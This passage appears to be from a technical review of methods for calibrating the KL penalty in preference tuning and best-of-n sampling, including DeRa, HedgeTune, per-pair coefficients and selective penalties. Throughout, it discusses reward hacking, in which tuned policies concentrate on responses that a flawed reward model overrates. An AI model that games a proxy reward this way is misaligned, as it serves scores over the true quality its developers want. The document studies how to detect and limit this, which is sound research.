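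Setting λ = 0 gives the reference model, λ = 1 gives the tuned model, and λ = 2 gives the policy at half the original β. In the three-response example, the tuned probabilities at β = 1 are 28%, 38% and 34%. Squaring them, dividing by the reference probabilities and rescaling gives 7%, 27% and 66%, which is the policy at β = 0.5.

DeRa applies the formula one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by mixing the two models' scores for the next token. The result is approximate because the exact probability of an opening word depends on the rewards of everything that could follow it. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to open an answer in two ways. One opening always leads to a reward of 1, and the other is equally likely to lead to 0 or 2. The optimal policy picks the uncertain opening 61% of the time at β = 1 and 79% of the time at β = 0.5, but DeRa's estimate for β = 0.5 is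 70%.

The approximation worked well on Reddit summaries. Liu and colleagues trained a T5-Large model at β = 0.1, then used DeRa to imitate coefficients from 0.2 down to 0.01. For comparison, they retrained the model with different coefficients. They used Google's PaLM 2 to judge summaries of 1,000 posts. Some coefficients below 0.1 gave better summaries, and DeRa's win rates generally agreed with those of the retrained models.

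In another test, PaLM 2 learned to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding claims. In the paper's example, the version closest to the reference model invented an argument, while the version equivalent to β = 0.05 was accurate. At β = 0.02, the model copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray text.

Running both models for every token doubles the time and memory needed to produce text. To avoid this, a developer can use DeRa to try several values of β and then retrain at the most promising one. But a judge still has to pick the best version.

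### Calibrating on a small trusted set

Soft best-of-$n$ sampling adjusts the regularization strength without training. It draws $n$ responses from the reference model and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. This approaches the closed-form optimum as $n$ grows. It becomes ordinary best-of-$n$ as $\beta$ falls to zero.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, choose β using responses that have both a proxy score and a true score. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses a property of the closed-form optimum. If $u$ is the true reward, then

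$$\frac{d}{d(1/\beta)}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[u] = \operatorname{Cov}_\pi(u, r),$$

where the covariance is over the tuned policy's own responses. While it is positive, reducing β improves quality. At the peak in true quality it is zero, so proxy scores no longer have any linear relation to quality among the responses the policy produces. A developer can check this with trusted scores for a sample of those responses. With 200 of them, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.07.

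Khalaf and colleagues state that the mean true reward has at most one turning point as 1/β increases, but it can have more. Suppose proxy scores are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and only responses that score between 0.5 and 0.8, or above 0.99, are good. The share of good responses is 31% under the reference model, 37% at β = 0.5, 22% at β = 0.1 and nearly 100% at β = 0.001. A calibration should therefore search a range of β rather than stop at the first value where the covariance is zero.

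In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for the 5% with the highest scores. Choosing β with HedgeTune gave a true reward about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on comparisons labeled by a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Optimizing for some of these proxies always reduced quality, so the best setting was to ignore them.

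In *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) tested soft best-of-n on prompts that probe for unsafe answers. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n gave more harmful answers when choosing among many candidates, and softer selection reduced the harm.

If a proxy is wrong more often than chance, its scores are still informative, because a developer can reverse them. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, allow for this by using the policy

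$$\pi(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{a}\;e^{w\,r(y)}.$$

The weight $w$ replaces 1/β and can be negative, while $a$ sharpens or flattens the reference model. They fitted both numbers on 200 multiple-choice science questions and tested them on another 4,041. They paired the reference model, LLaVA 1.5 7B, which was right 63.4% of the time, with simulated proxies of every accuracy from 0 to 100%. The fitted policy relied almost entirely on the most accurate proxies, ignored those near 40% (about chance on these questions), and inverted those below that.

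Here the weight has a real Bayesian meaning. Suppose a question has $k$ possible answers, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 to the answer it rates correct and 0 to the others. It is right with probability $p$, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong answers, whatever the reference model would say. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds of the proxy's answer by $p(k-1)/(1-p)$, so with $a = 1$,

$$w = \frac{1}{\beta} = \log\frac{p\,(k-1)}{1-p}.$$

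With four answers and $p = 0.7$, the factor is 7, which gives β ≈ 0.51. At $p = 0.25$, the weight is zero, and at $p = 0.1$ it is about −1.1. Trusted answers can determine β in this case because they show how often the proxy is right.

But Wang and colleagues maximize accuracy instead. The most accurate policy always gives the most likely answer, so maximizing accuracy favors increasing $a$ and $w$ together. They note that the best weights can be infinite, and their algorithm includes an optional penalty to prevent this.

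Another experiment pooled four small language models on grade-school mathematics problems, again with 200 problems for calibration. The fitted weights usually selected better answers than any single model's scores did. The gain was small when the strongest model, which was already right 81.5% of the time, wrote the candidate answers.

### A separate coefficient for each comparison

A reward model can be reliable on some responses and not on others, so several methods vary the penalty. *SP2DPO* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each comparison its own coefficient in the DPO loss. For 59,960 pairs of responses, three language models rated how large the difference in quality was and how confident they were in the label. Multiplying the ratings and rescaling gave coefficients between 0.03 and 0.3.

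Kruzhilov's analysis supports part of this design, since more reliable labels have a smaller noise scale, and dividing the KL weight by that scale gives them larger coefficients. The size of the quality gap seems less relevant, because the Bradley–Terry model already assumes that labelers agree more when the gap is large.

He et al. describe a larger KL coefficient β as a stronger update, although the closed-form optimum moves less from the reference model when β is larger. Each description is right for part of training. At the start, a β of 0.3 produces a gradient ten times as large as a β of 0.03 does. Once the pair's log-odds have shifted by about 10.4, the smaller β produces the larger gradient.

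The table compares their best per-pair schedule with the best single coefficient for four models. It shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent, with and without an adjustment for answer length.

| Model | Adjusted, single | Adjusted, per pair | Raw, single | Raw, per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 7.45 | 7.55 | 18.89 | 18.01 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41.08 | 42.15 | 54.22 | 55.59 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.57 | 31.23 | 26.77 | 27.76 |
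| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.80 | 34.19 | 33.66 | 33.73 |

This is weak evidence for per-pair coefficients. He and colleagues picked the best of many schedules by the adjusted win rate itself, but tried only three values for the single coefficient, none below 0.1. Their default schedule, which combines the ratings from all three models, had a slightly lower adjusted win rate than the best single coefficient on each of the three models where they report it. But it beat random coefficients from the same range, so the ratings contain some useful information.

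### Penalizing only doubtful or extreme scores

Developers can also reserve the KL penalty for responses whose rewards look doubtful. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in *GARDO* for an image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with a reward for rendering text legibly. They compared each image's rank on that reward with its rank on two other reward models. They penalized only the images that ranked much higher on the reward being optimized, about 10% of the total, and periodically reset the reference model.

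The table shows results after 600 training steps. HPSv3 is a separate model of people's preferences between images, which played no part in training.

| Method | Text accuracy | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| Penalty on every image, β = 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| Selective penalty, β = 0.04 | 0.91 | 9.22 | 19.89 |
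| Selective penalty with a diversity bonus, β = 0.04 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |

The selective penalty preserved almost all of the gain in text accuracy, but it needed a diversity bonus to match the original model's image quality. In the closed-form analysis, if some responses carry no penalty, the best policy puts all of their combined probability on the highest-scoring one. This may explain why the bonus was needed to preserve variety.

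*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adapts the form of the penalty to each prompt. It draws many candidate responses, estimates how tightly their scores cluster near the maximum, and then chooses a divergence from the range between KL, which allows aggressive selection, and chi-squared, which is more cautious. With scores from 0 to 1 and a penalty strength of 0.1, a candidate scoring 1 gets 22,026 times the weight of one scoring 0 under KL, 11 times under chi-squared, and 36 times under the divergence halfway between them.

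The tests covered mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with up to 1,024 candidates per prompt. Aggressive selection often reduced true quality when there were many candidates, while cautious selection stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally avoided both problems, but it requires the strength as an input, and its estimates can be noisy with fewer than 50 candidates.

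Hsu and colleagues call a distribution heavy-tailed when many responses score close to the maximum. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, heavy tails instead mean that rare responses have enormous errors. The estimate uses only proxy scores, so it can't show whether the highest scores are accurate.

### Choosing what to calibrate for

A calibration rule needs a target, and researchers don't agree on one. On Mistral 7B, per-pair coefficients raised the raw win rate by 1.0 percentage points but lowered the length-adjusted win rate by 1.3 points. Which result should count depends on whether a longer answer deserves credit for its length, and data alone can't settle that. Accuracy is a clear target for multiple-choice questions, but maximizing it gives no weight to variety.

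Developers could state a target and let data determine the coefficient. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this for the weight on a harm score. A developer sets a limit on expected harm, and the algorithm uses responses from the reference model to find the weight that keeps harm within the limit. A similar procedure could find the β that meets a stated limit on overrated responses. In the published algorithm, though, both β and the harm limit are inputs. Developers would still have to choose a target, but a stated target makes the choice easier to discuss and check.

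### Calibration data that share the raters' bias

Held-out comparisons from the same raters reflect the same preference for length, so calibrating on them will favor a β that is too small. Khalaf and colleagues suggest calibrating with a language-model judge, or with a reward model that takes too much compute for routine use, but either could reward the same faults as the proxy. In most experiments of this kind, the "true" reward is another model's score.

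Even a small set of better judgments can solve this. If careful experts had no preference for length, they would choose the longer response about 50% of the time. With 100 of their comparisons, the standard error would be 5 percentage points, small enough to expose the ordinary raters' 70% preference. Wang and colleagues likewise recommend calibrating with trusted or verifiable rewards, but warn that a misaligned calibration signal can amplify undesirable behavior.

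Once experts have revealed the bias, subtracting the unearned 0.85 from each long answer's reward would correct the error at any β. Raising β instead would also weaken the effect of accurate rewards. A small trusted set may therefore be more useful for correcting the reward than for choosing β.

### A policy that leaves the calibration data behind

Calibration on the reference model's responses can miss errors that become common after tuning. Suppose a reward model overrates one response in 1,000 by 0.5 and scores all the others correctly. If true quality is the same for every response, the closed-form optimum gives the shares in the middle column.

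| β | Overrated responses in the policy | Tilted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.1% | 0.00025 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 0.00028 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 0.0011 |
| 0.05 | 96% | 0.0069 |
| 0.02 | nearly 100% | 0.11 |

The last column shows Aminian and colleagues' measure of reward error, $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[e^{(u-r)^2/\beta}]$. At large β, it is close to the mean squared error on the reference model's responses. As β falls, it approaches the largest squared error on any response, here 0.25. A calibration set of 200 responses has an 82% chance of containing no overrated response, so a developer usually can't tell from it that reducing β from 0.1 to 0.05 would ruin the policy.

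Aminian and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the loss of true reward. One term rises with β and another falls, so in principle minimizing the limit could give a good β. But the limit depends on the unknown tilted error and on how often the reference model produces the best responses. Rewards in this analysis lie between 0 and 1, so the limit is informative only when it is below 1. If the reference model gives both the truly best response and the highest-scoring one a probability of 1%, this requires a tilted error below 0.0025.

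Soft best-of-n largely avoids this problem because it picks only from the reference model's candidates. With 50 candidates, at least one is overrated 4.9% of the time, so the method can't pick an overrated response more often than that at any β. Calibrating on 200 prompts with 50 candidates each would provide about ten overrated responses. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, so developers who use it need trusted judgments of the tuned policy's own responses, and new ones whenever β changes enough to alter what the policy writes.

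### A coefficient that depends on the training run

A β that is well calibrated for one training run may not work for another. In the image experiments, He and colleagues continued one run from 600 to 1,400 steps with β still at 0.04. Text accuracy rose from 0.92 to 0.96, but HPSv3 fell from 9.75 to 9.51, and a separate score for following complex prompts fell from 0.65 to 0.60. This may be partly because their method resets the reference model, so a constant β doesn't set a constant limit on how far the model can move from the original.

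DeRa's results, however, suggest that path effects were modest in that experiment. Its formula assumes that training reaches the closed-form optimum, yet its results generally agreed with those of separately trained models. But all the models used the same training method, so the agreement may not extend to runs with different data, optimizers or stopping points.

Developers can avoid part of the problem by calibrating after training ends. They can freeze the tuned model's weights, vary λ in DeRa, and have trusted judges choose among the resulting versions. They then know how the model behaves at the chosen strength, whether or not training reached its optimum. However, users must run two models for every token, and the developer must repeat the calibration after any further training.
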